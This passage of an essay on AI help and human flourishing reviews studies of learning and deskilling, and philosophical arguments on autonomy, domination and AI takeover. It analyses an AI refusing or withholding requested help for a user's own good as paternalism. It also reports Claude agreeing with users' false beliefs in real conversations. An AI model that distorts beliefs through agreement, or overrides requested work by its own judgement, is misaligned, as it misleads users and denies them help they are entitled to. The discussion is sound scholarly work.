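The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned to recognise them.

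Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
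| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so the percentages are only suggestive. Still, they suggest that learning depends on more than how hard a person works. The people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their errors took longest and learned least. The two who scored highest let the assistant write the code, then asked it questions to understand the code better.

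The researchers also had trouble keeping people from using AI. In their first pilot, 35 per cent of the group that was supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second pilot after a stricter warning. Even people who had agreed not to use the AI found it hard to ignore, like the visible corridor in Yudkowsky's computer game.

Both experiments tested people soon after the help, but Fan describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) with a surprise test 45 days later. Among 120 undergraduates, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. Fan also reports evidence from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that an AI could easily solve, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised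 ones. The chain of effects predicts this pattern, though other things in students' lives changed over the same period.

Sometimes help doesn't change a person's skill. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people used AI for tasks such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review. Their work improved while they had the AI, but the improvement disappeared in later tasks they did alone. An office worker who only needs to produce a decent performance review loses nothing by this, though she would have reason to complain if she had thought she was learning to write.

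### Losing a skill already learned

Students and programmers in these trials failed to learn something new, but a doctor who relies on an AI might lose a skill she has had for years. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as she works.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics began using AI routinely, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in colonoscopies they did without AI. But the study had no control group, and the doctors' patients or workload might also have changed, so Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research rather than proof that using AI caused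 the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with a system called GI Genius, and then without it again. The seven inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9 per cent of colonoscopies at first, 39.5 per cent with the AI and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the rates in the first and last periods were almost the same. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

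The trial was small and could have missed a modest change, and three of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last period. Still, its results make a fall as steep as the one in the earlier study unlikely. That fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, which is below the plausible ranges in Norway, where the lower limits were 0.79 for the inexperienced doctors and 0.76 for the experienced ones. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths. The Norwegian researchers had hoped that doctors would learn from the AI and keep finding more growths without it, but that didn't happen.

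One reason to expect less harm here than in the school experiment is that the endoscopist still steers the camera and has to look at everything the AI marks. A student who copies a solution may do no mathematics.

### Working less and learning more

Some experiments found that people learned more with AI. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words. One group then practised by rewriting a job application letter with an AI tool that applied the principles to their text, another practised without it, and a third didn't practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter alone.

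People who had practised with the AI typed about a quarter as much as those who had practised without it, and said they had made less effort. But they wrote better letters in the final test (d = 0.38), and were still ahead a day later (d = 0.41). A language model graded the letters, but human judges who didn't know who had used AI also slightly preferred the letters from the AI group. Of 150 other people who read a description of the experiment, 65 per cent predicted the opposite result.

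A second experiment compared help from the AI with help from 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience. The editors revised participants' letters and commented on them. In the final test, people who had practised with the AI scored a little higher than those who had received an editor's help (d = 0.20), though the human judges rated the two groups equally likely to get an interview.

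A third experiment suggested why the AI helped. People who only read a letter that the AI had rewritten, without practising, did as well in the test as people who had practised with the AI, and better than people who had practised alone (d = 0.37). A good letter shows a reader what "use fewer words" looks like. But as Lira and colleagues point out, the answer to a mathematics problem often doesn't show how anyone reached it. Reading that (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 is 5/16 doesn't make you better at multiplying fractions. This difference may be the best explanation of why the experiments with fractions and letters had opposite results.

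The experiment covered one kind of letter over at most two days, and the test rewarded the same five principles that the AI applied. It is therefore weak evidence that years of help would make the novelist a better writer, but it does refute the claim that people who make less effort must learn less.

Other trials found gains too. Contractor and Reyes let some university students use AI while they studied a topic and wrote an essay. According to Fan, of the 211 participants, those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI. Most of that gain remained a week later. Students who had used the AI to explain ideas wrote better essays on their own the following week, while those who had used it to generate text lost the improvement once they no longer had the AI. In another trial Fan reviews, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding with empathy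 while an AI assessed and guided them, and improved by nearly a full standard deviation.

Some results are null. Fan describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025; a different Fan) in which 117 people wrote essays. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned or how motivated they were.

Published results probably make the gains look larger than they are. Fan cites an analysis of experiments in mathematics education that found a moderate average benefit from AI but also substantial signs of publication bias, the tendency for successes to be published more often than failures. In a separate review of 56 studies, only 21 per cent had enough participants to meet the usual minimum standard. Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is weakening skills across the population, because the companies with data on millions of users don't test what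 those users can do without AI.

The postman's domino puzzle shows that help can increase a person's skill while depriving him of an achievement. If the AI tells him to count the colours, he can no longer claim to have found the proof himself. But he has learned a trick that works on other boards, and may solve the next puzzle without help. Someone who mainly wants to get good at puzzles could reasonably accept the hint, but he should not if it matters more to him to solve this one himself.

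### Scaffolding

Scaffolding is help that supports a learner's own attempt and is withdrawn as competence grows. A father teaching his daughter to ride a bicycle holds the saddle while she pedals and steers, loosens his grip as she steadies, and eventually lets go. The idea is closely associated with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Learners don't need help with easier tasks, and when a task is much harder, the helper ends up doing it.

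Psychologists have found that learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder, and they call the difficulties that have this effect "desirable difficulties". Recalling a method and finding your own mistakes are part of how you learn. Help that supports learning therefore removes difficulties that teach nothing, such as confusing instructions, and leaves the useful ones.

The trials partly support this. Hints did less harm than solutions in the school experiment, and programmers who asked for explanations seemed to learn more than those who asked for finished code. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Only ChatGPT's hints led to significantly more learning than no help, but the two kinds of hint did not differ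 significantly. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor barred from giving answers could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning.

A helper can also hold back too much. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which an AI commented on the work of 329 students. Of those who received only reflective questions, 12.1 per cent revised their work, compared with 27.5 per cent of those who also received specific instructions. Beginners may not know how to act on a question like "How could you make this clearer?" A firm rule against giving answers can be a mistake for the same reason. Lira and colleagues note that Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, challenges students to solve problems without direct answers, but participants in Lira and colleagues' own study learned most when they saw a finished example.

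These trials mostly tested what kind of help to give. They provide much less evidence about how to withdraw it, which is also part of scaffolding. Liu and colleagues abruptly removed an AI that had always been available to give answers, so their results don't show how people would have done if it had given shorter and shorter hints over a month.

They also used chatbots that weren't designed for users' long-term good. Liu and colleagues make this point, contrasting such systems with a mentor who notices that a student keeps coming back for solutions and talks to him about it. A benevolent AI could presumably do the same, for example by remembering that the novelist had asked for help with dialogue 40 times and suggesting that she try the next scene alone.

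The novelist might not welcome this. Most people in Liu and colleagues' second experiment wanted answers from the AI and got them. If she asks to be taught, the AI can scaffold her work with her agreement. But if she asks only for a better scene and the AI gives her a hint instead, it has decided for her that she ought to be learning.

### Enjoying the work

The evidence on enjoyment is thinner and more favourable to AI. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment reported high enjoyment with or without the assistant, although those without it felt they had learned more. Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI enjoyed learning more. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites several reviews and experiments in which students were more motivated when their teaching included AI. Some of this effect may come from novelty, which wears off.

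The work an AI leaves for people to do probably matters more than whether they have an AI. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that people who play a passive part in the early, creative stage of a job can be less satisfied and produce worse work. Better writers may mind this most. If an AI invents a novelist's plot and leaves her to polish the sentences, it may take away her reason for writing, whereas checking her spelling only removes a task she finds dull.

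A person who enjoys writing with an AI may not enjoy writing alone afterwards. If she gets used to the AI doing the tedious parts, writing alone may seem more tedious than it did before. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and see whether they still chose to write alone when they could.

### When losing a skill is a loss

Nearly all these experiments measure harm by testing people after taking the AI away, but a dependable AI would usually still be there. Most people who own a washing machine would wash sheets badly by hand, and it would be odd to call them worse off for it. So a drop in unaided ability is not enough to show that someone has been harmed.

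One reason to keep a skill is that the help might fail. How much this matters depends on how often it fails and what happens when it does. Suppose an AI raises the share of patients in whom a doctor finds a growth from 30 to 40 per cent, but after years of relying on it she would find one in only 24 per cent without it. If the AI is out of order one day in 20, she will find growths in 39.2 per cent of her patients overall. The figure would be 39.5 per cent if she had kept her old skill, and 30 per cent if she had never used the AI. Her patients are much better off with the AI, even though she has become worse at working alone.

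That calculation assumes her skill makes no difference while the AI is working. With present systems it often does, because somebody has to notice their mistakes. Shen and Tamkin worry for this reason that programmers who learn with AI may be unable to check the code it writes. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 36.9 per cent of whom described doing work with AI that had previously been beyond them. The survey also found that developers had to keep supplying the judgement the AI lacked. A fully competent AI would need less checking, so this reason for keeping skills would weaken as AI improved.

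Learning one skill can also make it possible to learn others. Liu and colleagues accept that people can leave fractions to a calculator, but point out that a child who doesn't understand fractions can't go on to algebra. Even if she never needed algebra, she would have lost the chance to find out whether she liked mathematics, and losing such chances leaves her with fewer options when she chooses her own course in life as an adult.

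People also value some skills for their own sake. A retired pianist gains nothing practical from being able to play, and a recording would sound better, but losing the use of her hands would be a disaster for her. A perfectionist such as Bradford and a desire theorist would explain this differently, but both could agree that the pianist would have lost a great deal and that an accountant who has forgotten long division has probably lost very little.

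A loss of persistence is harder to dismiss than the loss of any single skill, because people need persistence for almost everything difficult they choose to do. If help with fractions made someone less willing to struggle with a novel or a troubled marriage, the harm would be serious even if that person never needed fractions. No experiment described here tested whether the effect spreads from one activity to another. Liu and colleagues, for instance, gave people only the same kind of problem before and after they removed the AI.

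It also matters whether the person chose the loss. Someone who stops practising French because she would rather paint has made an ordinary decision about how to live. The novelist might instead ask for help with one scene at a time and discover after five years that she can no longer plot a book. She never decided to give up that skill, and no single request would have seemed worth refusing. An AI that cared about her could tell her what was happening while the skill was still easy to recover. A child who has grown up with the AI's help has no earlier skill to recover and can't easily judge what she has missed.

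## Judgement handed over and dependence on a helper's goodwill

A novelist who has forgotten how to plot a book can still decide whether to write one. If she leaves that decision to the AI as well, she loses something besides skill, even if the advice is good and she could have ignored it. She may also be able to act on the decisions she still makes herself only because a much stronger helper lets her.

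### Agency and autonomy

The philosopher Philipp Koralus distinguishes agency from autonomy in a keynote lecture for the University of Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI*. He uses "agency" to mean the ability to take effective means to your ends, while autonomy requires the ends, and the judgements behind them, to be your own. A woman who wants to visit her sister but can't afford the fare has autonomy but little agency. A man who buys whatever his phone recommends, and has it within the hour, has plenty of agency, but it is unclear whether the ends he achieves are his own.

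Koralus thinks AI makes it difficult for people to keep both their agency and their own judgement. Those who don't use it will fall behind those who do, and so lose agency. But users will get more from AI as they hand over more of their thinking, because giving it a broad goal often works better than supervising every step. At some point their apparent judgement is no longer theirs, which he describes as switching on "autocomplete for life".

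In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), Koralus rejects the idea that an AI could preserve whatever is worth having in agency and autonomy simply by aiming at people's well-being in a reasonably liberal way. He is worried about nudging, which means arranging people's options so that they tend to choose what is good for them, as when a canteen puts the fruit in front of the cake. A canteen nudges only its own customers, but an AI that nudged everyone about everything could shape what a whole society thinks without anybody noticing, and Koralus warns of "soft totalitarianism". He also believes that people find out what is true by learning separately and adapting as they go, which they would do less if one system steered them all.

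Koralus models his alternative on philosophical conversation. A good questioner can change your mind and leave your autonomy intact, because the new view is still your own. But he admits that no particular sequence of questions distinguishes a philosopher from a sophist. The difference is whether the questioner is trying to find the truth, which a user can't check by reading the questions.

Perry (2023), in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, imagines a chatbot that asks questions and gives no advice. When a man comes home miserable because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes, it asks when else he has felt like this and what those occasions had in common. Perry prefers this to a benevolent AI, which she thinks would take over people's moral agency and wrongly treat their values as fixed. Her chatbot would still influence the man by choosing which of his memories to ask about, but he could at least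 see the questions and disagree with where they led.

### A career choice

The woman who no longer likes her job tells the AI that she wants to work outdoors and earn a decent wage. It finds jobs she had never heard of. When it mentions that park rangers often work weekends, she crosses that job off. So far, the AI has changed her mind only by giving her facts she could weigh against what she wanted.

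Two jobs remain, and the AI scores each of them out of ten.

| Job | Time outdoors | Pay | Total if they count equally | Total if time outdoors counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Surveyor | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

Gardening scores higher if time outdoors gets more than about 57 per cent of the weight, but the woman never said how much weight it should get. Suppose the AI weighs time outdoors and money equally and tells her that surveying suits her best, and she enrols on a course without asking how it reached that answer. She chose to follow the advice, but the decision is no longer her own because the AI decided how much money should matter to her.

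A benevolent AI would presumably try to get the figure right, perhaps by noticing that she turns down overtime on sunny days, but there may be no right figure to find. Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that values are often incommensurable, so a person may have several good careers open to her and no single best one. People develop their tastes and characters by choosing in such cases, which he considers a good reason to leave the choice to them. If he is right, the woman may settle how much she cares about being outdoors partly by becoming a gardener, and the AI can't discover a preference she hasn't formed yet.

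The AI could easily give the decision back to her. It could say that gardening is the better choice if time outdoors matters to her at least a third more than pay, and ask whether it does. She might say she would be happy with either job and ask the AI to pick. The decision would still be hers, much as if she had tossed a coin, because she has considered both jobs and accepts either. But if she would have enrolled just as readily on an accountancy course if the AI had suggested it, her choice depends on the AI's judgement and hardly on her own.

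She might also never actually decide. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a new life and drifting into one. Opting means facing a choice that may be irreversible and making it one's own, while drifting means getting there through inertia or circumstance. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. The woman could work through a sensible ranked list, training plan and application form without ever asking herself whether she wants to be a surveyor.

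People sometimes drift into lives they enjoy, as Ji accepts, so anyone who cares only about how the woman's life turns out will see no problem. But a forecast that she will be satisfied isn't enough for her to decide, because years of surveying may change what satisfies her, and she also has to consider whether she wants to change in that way.

### Advice that changes what a person values

An AI might also change the woman's values while it helps her act on them. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide autonomy into competence, which includes the ability to make informed judgements, and authenticity, which requires a person's values to be her own. They think authenticity depends partly on how she acquired those values, since she might wholeheartedly endorse something that an illegitimate influence led her to believe. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change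 of values authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, she must be able, at least in principle, to become aware of the change, because otherwise she can't ask whether it fits her deepest commitments.

In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. These people tended to follow the assistant's bias in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it contradicted it. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more errors than others after the researchers took it away.

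Neither experiment shows that a person's deepest values changed. An opinion about social media is fairly superficial, and a misread image is a mistake. Buijsman and colleagues infer that small shifts could accumulate over many interactions, which is plausible but would take years to test. A benevolent AI wouldn't have a planted bias, but it would need some view of what is good for people in order to aim at their good, and they might adopt that view.

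People also absorb values from their parents without noticing, and few think those values aren't their own. The proposed condition allows for this, because it requires only that a person be able to notice the influence. An adult can do so by comparing her parents with other people's, but a similar comparison would be much harder if everyone she knew took advice from the same AI.

Buijsman and colleagues suggest several safeguards, some of which protect competence. An AI could warn users when it is likely to be wrong, for instance because a case is unlike those in its training data. Their example is NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. It can count painkillers that the patient bought for a pet, so a note that a vet prescribed them would give the doctor a reason to disregard the result. Doctors would also need to be free to do so. At present, those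 who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk losing their licences.

People and AI could also do separate tasks, so that the person isn't left checking the AI's work. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI read the images independently, and patients had further tests if either found something suspicious. The screening detected more cancers, and the radiologist still practised the whole skill. Where people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI.

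A highly competent AI would make fewer mistakes for these measures to catch, so the proposals for authenticity matter more in its case. One is "positive friction", which means slowing users down so that they think about what they want. The career AI could ask the woman to rank her priorities before showing her any jobs. Buijsman and colleagues say researchers still need to test how well this works. They also propose that an AI should adapt to its user's values so that she doesn't end up adapting to its own. But an AI that adapted too closely might make it harder for her to change. If she said at 25 that money came first, it might still be showing her only well-paid jobs at 40.

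### What people already hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for these problems in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit her values. Deferring to someone or losing a skill counts only if it leads to one of these.

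Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs ahead of wildlife, against her own values. Or it might misstate her position in a public comment she asked it to write.

The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and used Claude itself to rate them. The user's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. For example, they rated a conversation as having severe potential to distort moral judgements if the user systematically left those judgements to the AI. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common kind, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each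 appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with them, for instance by confirming that the government was watching them. A benevolent and competent AI wouldn't do that, but what it would do is less clear in many of the other cases, where users got what they had asked for. Some asked whether they had been wrong in a quarrel and accepted Claude's answer. Others asked what to say to a partner and seemed to send Claude's words unchanged. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort actions were most often about personal relationships, followed by work and careers.

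In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with any of the three kinds of potential received a higher than average share of thumbs up. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by saying they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. An AI that judged its help by whether people were pleased would therefore miss some of the harm.

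The study can't show how often people actually lost control of their judgement. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they usually didn't know what the user did next, and they couldn't tell what the user would have decided without Claude. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and taken distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and they expect the true figures to be higher. Claude's ratings were also imprecise. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Other assistants, with different users, might give different results.

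Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but their method could hardly have detected the kind that worries Buijsman and colleagues. It relied on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. A user whose values had changed without her noticing would express no regret, so she would look like a satisfied user in the data.

### The kind master

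Suppose the AI avoids all these problems. It shows people how it weighs their priorities, leaves their values alone and never interferes with their choices. According to an argument by the philosopher Philip Pettit, the people it helps might still be unfree.

Pettit argues that freedom requires the absence of domination. A person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if they never use it. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master lets him choose his work and his friends and never gives him an order. If freedom were just the absence of interference, this slave would be free for as long as the kindness lasted. Pettit thinks the slave is clearly unfree, because he can do as he likes only with his master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow.

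In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this to superintelligent AI. He argues that an AI able to interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests would dominate them however friendly it was, just as pets are still pets when their owners are kind. On this view, even if the woman writes her novel and becomes a gardener, she does so with the permission of an AI that could have prevented both.

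The master might lose his temper, or die and leave the slave to a cruel nephew, so the slave has to keep him happy and speak carefully. A benevolent AI, by assumption, will not turn cruel, and nobody has to flatter it. This removes much of what makes the slave's position frightening, but people's freedom still depends on the AI's will. Outside the thought experiment, nobody could be so sure of an AI's goodwill, and everyone would have the slave's reasons for fear.

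Someone who thinks only actual interference matters will say that an AI's unused power to interfere is harmless. Your neighbour could burn your house down tonight, but it would be strange to call you unfree because of that. A defender of Pettit can answer that your neighbour can't do it at will, since the police would come for him. This is a good answer, but the argument about AI then depends on whether anything could restrain the AI in a similar way.

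Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether domination by a friendly AI would be so bad, even if it made people less free. Many religious believers think God could overrule them at any moment and do not consider this a misfortune. But they usually also think God has a right to rule, and it isn't clear what would give an AI that right.

Power over people isn't always domination. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach acts for their benefit. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power, and discusses the view that power over someone is illegitimate unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. A benevolent AI would meet this condition, but so would the kind master, so Pettit would require more.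 The coach's players also agreed to join the team and can leave it.

### Laws, exits and rivals

The law can protect people from a human master because the police and courts are stronger than he is. They would not be stronger than an AI with overwhelming power. If such an AI obeyed the law only because it chose to, people would still depend on its will. To end that dependence, a limit would have to hold even if the AI wanted to break it, perhaps because people controlled its power supply and it had no way to take over. An AI limited in this way would no longer have overwhelming power, so it might be unable to prevent a disaster its designers hadn't foreseen. Bales mentions that a group of AI systems could set up institutions to restrain its members. This would be safer than relying on a single AI's promise, though people would then depend on the group.

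Being able to leave also affects whether someone is dominated. A slave who could walk away and find paid work nearby would hardly be a slave. But a person who stops using an AI's help doesn't necessarily escape its power. If the woman moves to a valley where nobody uses the AI, but it could still stop her from planting a garden there, she is as dominated as before.

People may find it hard to give up the help because they need somewhere else to turn. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of users who relied moderately or severely on Claude had no other support or had rejected it. Giving up the help would be harder still for people who had lost the skills to manage alone. A benevolent AI could make leaving easier by maintaining schools, farms and hospitals that didn't need it. People would then depend less on its help, but this would not limit its power.

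Rival helpers would limit it more directly. Someone with ten bakeries nearby doesn't depend on any one baker's goodwill, and Bales suggests that if several AI systems were competing for power, people might side with some against others. This works only if the systems are about equally strong and sometimes disagree. But benevolent AIs might agree about a great deal, and if they all concluded that a climber should stay off a dangerous route, she would have no ally among them.

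All three protections work by keeping the AI from being overwhelmingly powerful, so the objection from domination is an objection to the AI's power and only indirectly to its help. A weak AI could help people a great deal without dominating anyone. A very powerful AI could dominate even people who had never accepted its help, so a writer who turned down its help with a novel would be no less exposed to domination.

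### Taking part in decisions

An AI can become powerful without people becoming powerless. As Bales points out, one person can gain the power to do things without taking it from anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer may get rich, and her patients can also do more than before. Besides domination, he describes two ways people might lose power: incapacitation, in which they can no longer build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

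Bales assumes that the AI does not care about human flourishing, and concludes that even then the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require an extremely powerful AI. He finds the existing arguments that such an AI will exist speculative. If the AI is benevolent instead, incapacitation becomes much less likely, since the AI would want people to be able to live well. Benevolence does less to rule out disenfranchisement, because an AI that aimed at everyone's good might reasonably decide that it would run the courts and the economy better than people do.

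Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The people might flourish but would have no say in most of what happened. He leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment.

Tasioulas argues that people would lose something even if the AI governed well, because we care about how someone reaches a decision as well as the result. With a cancer diagnosis, as with the feverish child's, accuracy may be all that matters. But a robot judge has no share in human solidarity, and a defendant can't hold it accountable as he could a fellow citizen, even if it is less biased and more consistent than a human judge.

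Tasioulas also argues that living well consists largely in successfully doing worthwhile things, not just in feeling content. He thinks taking part in politics affirms that citizens are free and equal, besides any improvement it makes to decisions. Many people seem willing to give up some of this participation. He cites a poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI, though he links this to disillusionment with democracy.

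Human participation has a drawback if the AI would decide better. A man who spends an extra year in prison because his judge was harsher than the one in the next courtroom might gladly have let the AI decide. Tasioulas recognises that consistency matters too, and doesn't claim that one answer will always be best. His case is weakest for questions like the right dose of a drug, and strongest where several answers are equally reasonable, such as how a city should divide its money between parks and libraries, because people then lose little by deciding for themselves.

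Citizens might choose the goals and leave the means to the AI, for example by voting for cleaner air and letting it plan the bus routes. But the plan that cuts pollution most might leave out the poorest district, so they would have to vote on that too. The AI would also have to abide by their votes. If it could overrule them whenever it thought best, the citizens would only be advising a ruler, even if the ruler nearly always took their advice.

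## When offering or withholding help is paternalistic

An AI that never overruled anyone would still have to choose which help to give and which to withhold. Suppose the novelist asks it to fix a flat scene, and it gives her a hint instead because it thinks she ought to learn to write dialogue. She can ignore the hint, and the AI hasn't changed her book, but she may still feel that it has treated her like a child. Whether she is right depends on what counts as paternalism, which philosophers define in different ways.

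### Three accounts of paternalism

Gerald Dworkin treats paternalism as interfering with a person, without her consent, for her own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets to protect them fits this description. A surgeon who operates on a willing patient isn't acting paternalistically, because the patient has consented. Neither is a police officer who stops a drunk man from driving to protect other people.

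On Seana Shiffrin's account, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's in a matter within that person's control, even if they don't interfere. Suppose you ask a friend to pick up a bottle of wine on his way over, and he comes without it because he thinks you drink too much. You can still buy one yourself, but how much you drink at home is up to you, and he has acted on his judgement about it instead of yours.

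Jonathan Quong argues that trying to benefit someone is paternalistic when it rests on a low opinion of that person's ability to run their own life. A father might send his grown son groceries every week instead of money because he is sure the son would waste the money. The son is free to throw the groceries away, but sending them is still paternalistic on Quong's account because the father's reason is insulting.

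An act can be paternalistic and still be right. Most people would hold back a drunk friend who wanted to swim out to sea at night, and the friend would probably thank them later. Paternalism needs justification, but a tactless offer of help needs much less than a forced operation does.

### Four things the AI could do

The table applies the three accounts to four things the AI could do for the novelist's own good.

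| What the AI does | Paternalistic for Dworkin? | For Shiffrin? | For Quong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces her ending after she has said no | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it thinks she can't judge what is good for her |
| Offers, unasked, to write the ending | No | No, if it leaves the choice to her | Depends on why it offers |
| Secretly repairs a hole in her plot | Yes, if this interferes with what she is trying to do | Yes | Yes, if it hides the repair because it distrusts her judgement |
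| Refuses to write a scene so that she will improve | No, unless a refusal can be interference | Yes | Yes, if it thinks she can't judge when she needs help |

Forcing help on someone is the clearest case of paternalism, but even that doesn't have to imply a low view of the person. If you pull a stranger out of the path of a bus, you assume only that she hasn't seen it, and she may otherwise run her life extremely well.

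A plain offer isn't paternalistic on Dworkin's account because the novelist can refuse it without penalty. She may have to explain her refusal or resist temptation, but the AI hasn't interfered with her. The offer isn't paternalistic on Shiffrin's account either, as long as the AI leaves the decision to her. On Quong's account, however, it can be paternalistic if it rests on a low opinion of her. Suppose the AI notices that she has missed three deadlines, concludes that she can't organise her life, and offers to take over her calendar. That offer rests on a negative judgment about her, which the AI wouldn't be making if it offered the same help, in the same words, to every writer who signed up.

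An AI that does nearly everything better than people do will usually believe, correctly, that the person it offers to help would do the task less well. That belief alone doesn't make the offer paternalistic. If it did, the AI could hardly offer anyone help. An accountant who offers to do your tax return also thinks he would do it better, and few people feel insulted. Likewise, the AI can think it writes better endings than the novelist does, and its offer to write hers would be paternalistic only if it also thought she was unfit to decide who should write it.

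Secret help takes away the chance to refuse. An AI might keep its help secret out of kindness, because open offers can be a burden. The son who bathes his mother had to justify turning down a robotic carer, and an AI that secretly kept the bathwater at a safe temperature would spare him that, but only by making the decision itself. On Shiffrin's account, this is paternalism if the decision was his, however small the intervention.

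Dworkin's account gives less uniform results. A secret hint interferes with the retired postman's attempt to find the domino proof by himself, while secretly mending his dripping tap interferes with almost nothing. On Quong's account, the reason for the secrecy matters. People hide birthday presents because surprises are fun, whereas an AI that hides its help because it thinks the postman would foolishly turn it down has a low view of his judgement.

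A person can also agree to receive help that she won't notice. The novelist might tell the AI to correct her spelling without mentioning it. She has then consented to every correction, even those she doesn't know about, and she can ask for a list.

### Refusing help for someone's own good

Suppose the novelist asks the AI for a scene on Monday, and it writes one. On Tuesday it decides that she would learn more by writing the scene herself, so it deletes its version. Now suppose it had instead refused on Monday for the same reason. Either way, she has to write the scene herself because the AI thinks the practice will do her good.

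Deleting the scene is worse than refusing to help, because the scene was already hers. But destroying her work is a separate wrong from paternalism, and it would be just as bad if the AI did it out of spite. On Shiffrin's account, the refusal and the deletion are both paternalistic because the AI decides how she should spend her effort, which was for her to decide. A refusal can even be more seriously paternalistic than unwanted help. An unwanted spelling correction takes a second to undo, but a refusal to help with her research could set her back a year.

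Whether a refusal to help is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. A friend who won't help you carry a sofa because he has a bad back is not being paternalistic, but one who won't because he thinks you need the exercise is. People often refuse because they are tired or have other things to do. An AI with time for everybody has few such reasons. When it refuses something harmless to others, it most likely thinks the refusal is good for the person, so its refusals are more likely than a friend's to be paternalistic.

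The AI might have one other innocent reason to refuse. A piano teacher who won't play at a pupil's wedding may simply want to teach and not perform. Likewise, an AI that a company built only to teach could decline to write finished scenes without judging the novelist. That reason doesn't apply to an AI that writes scenes for everyone else but refuses her because she seems to be getting lazy.

### Whether a refusal interferes with anything

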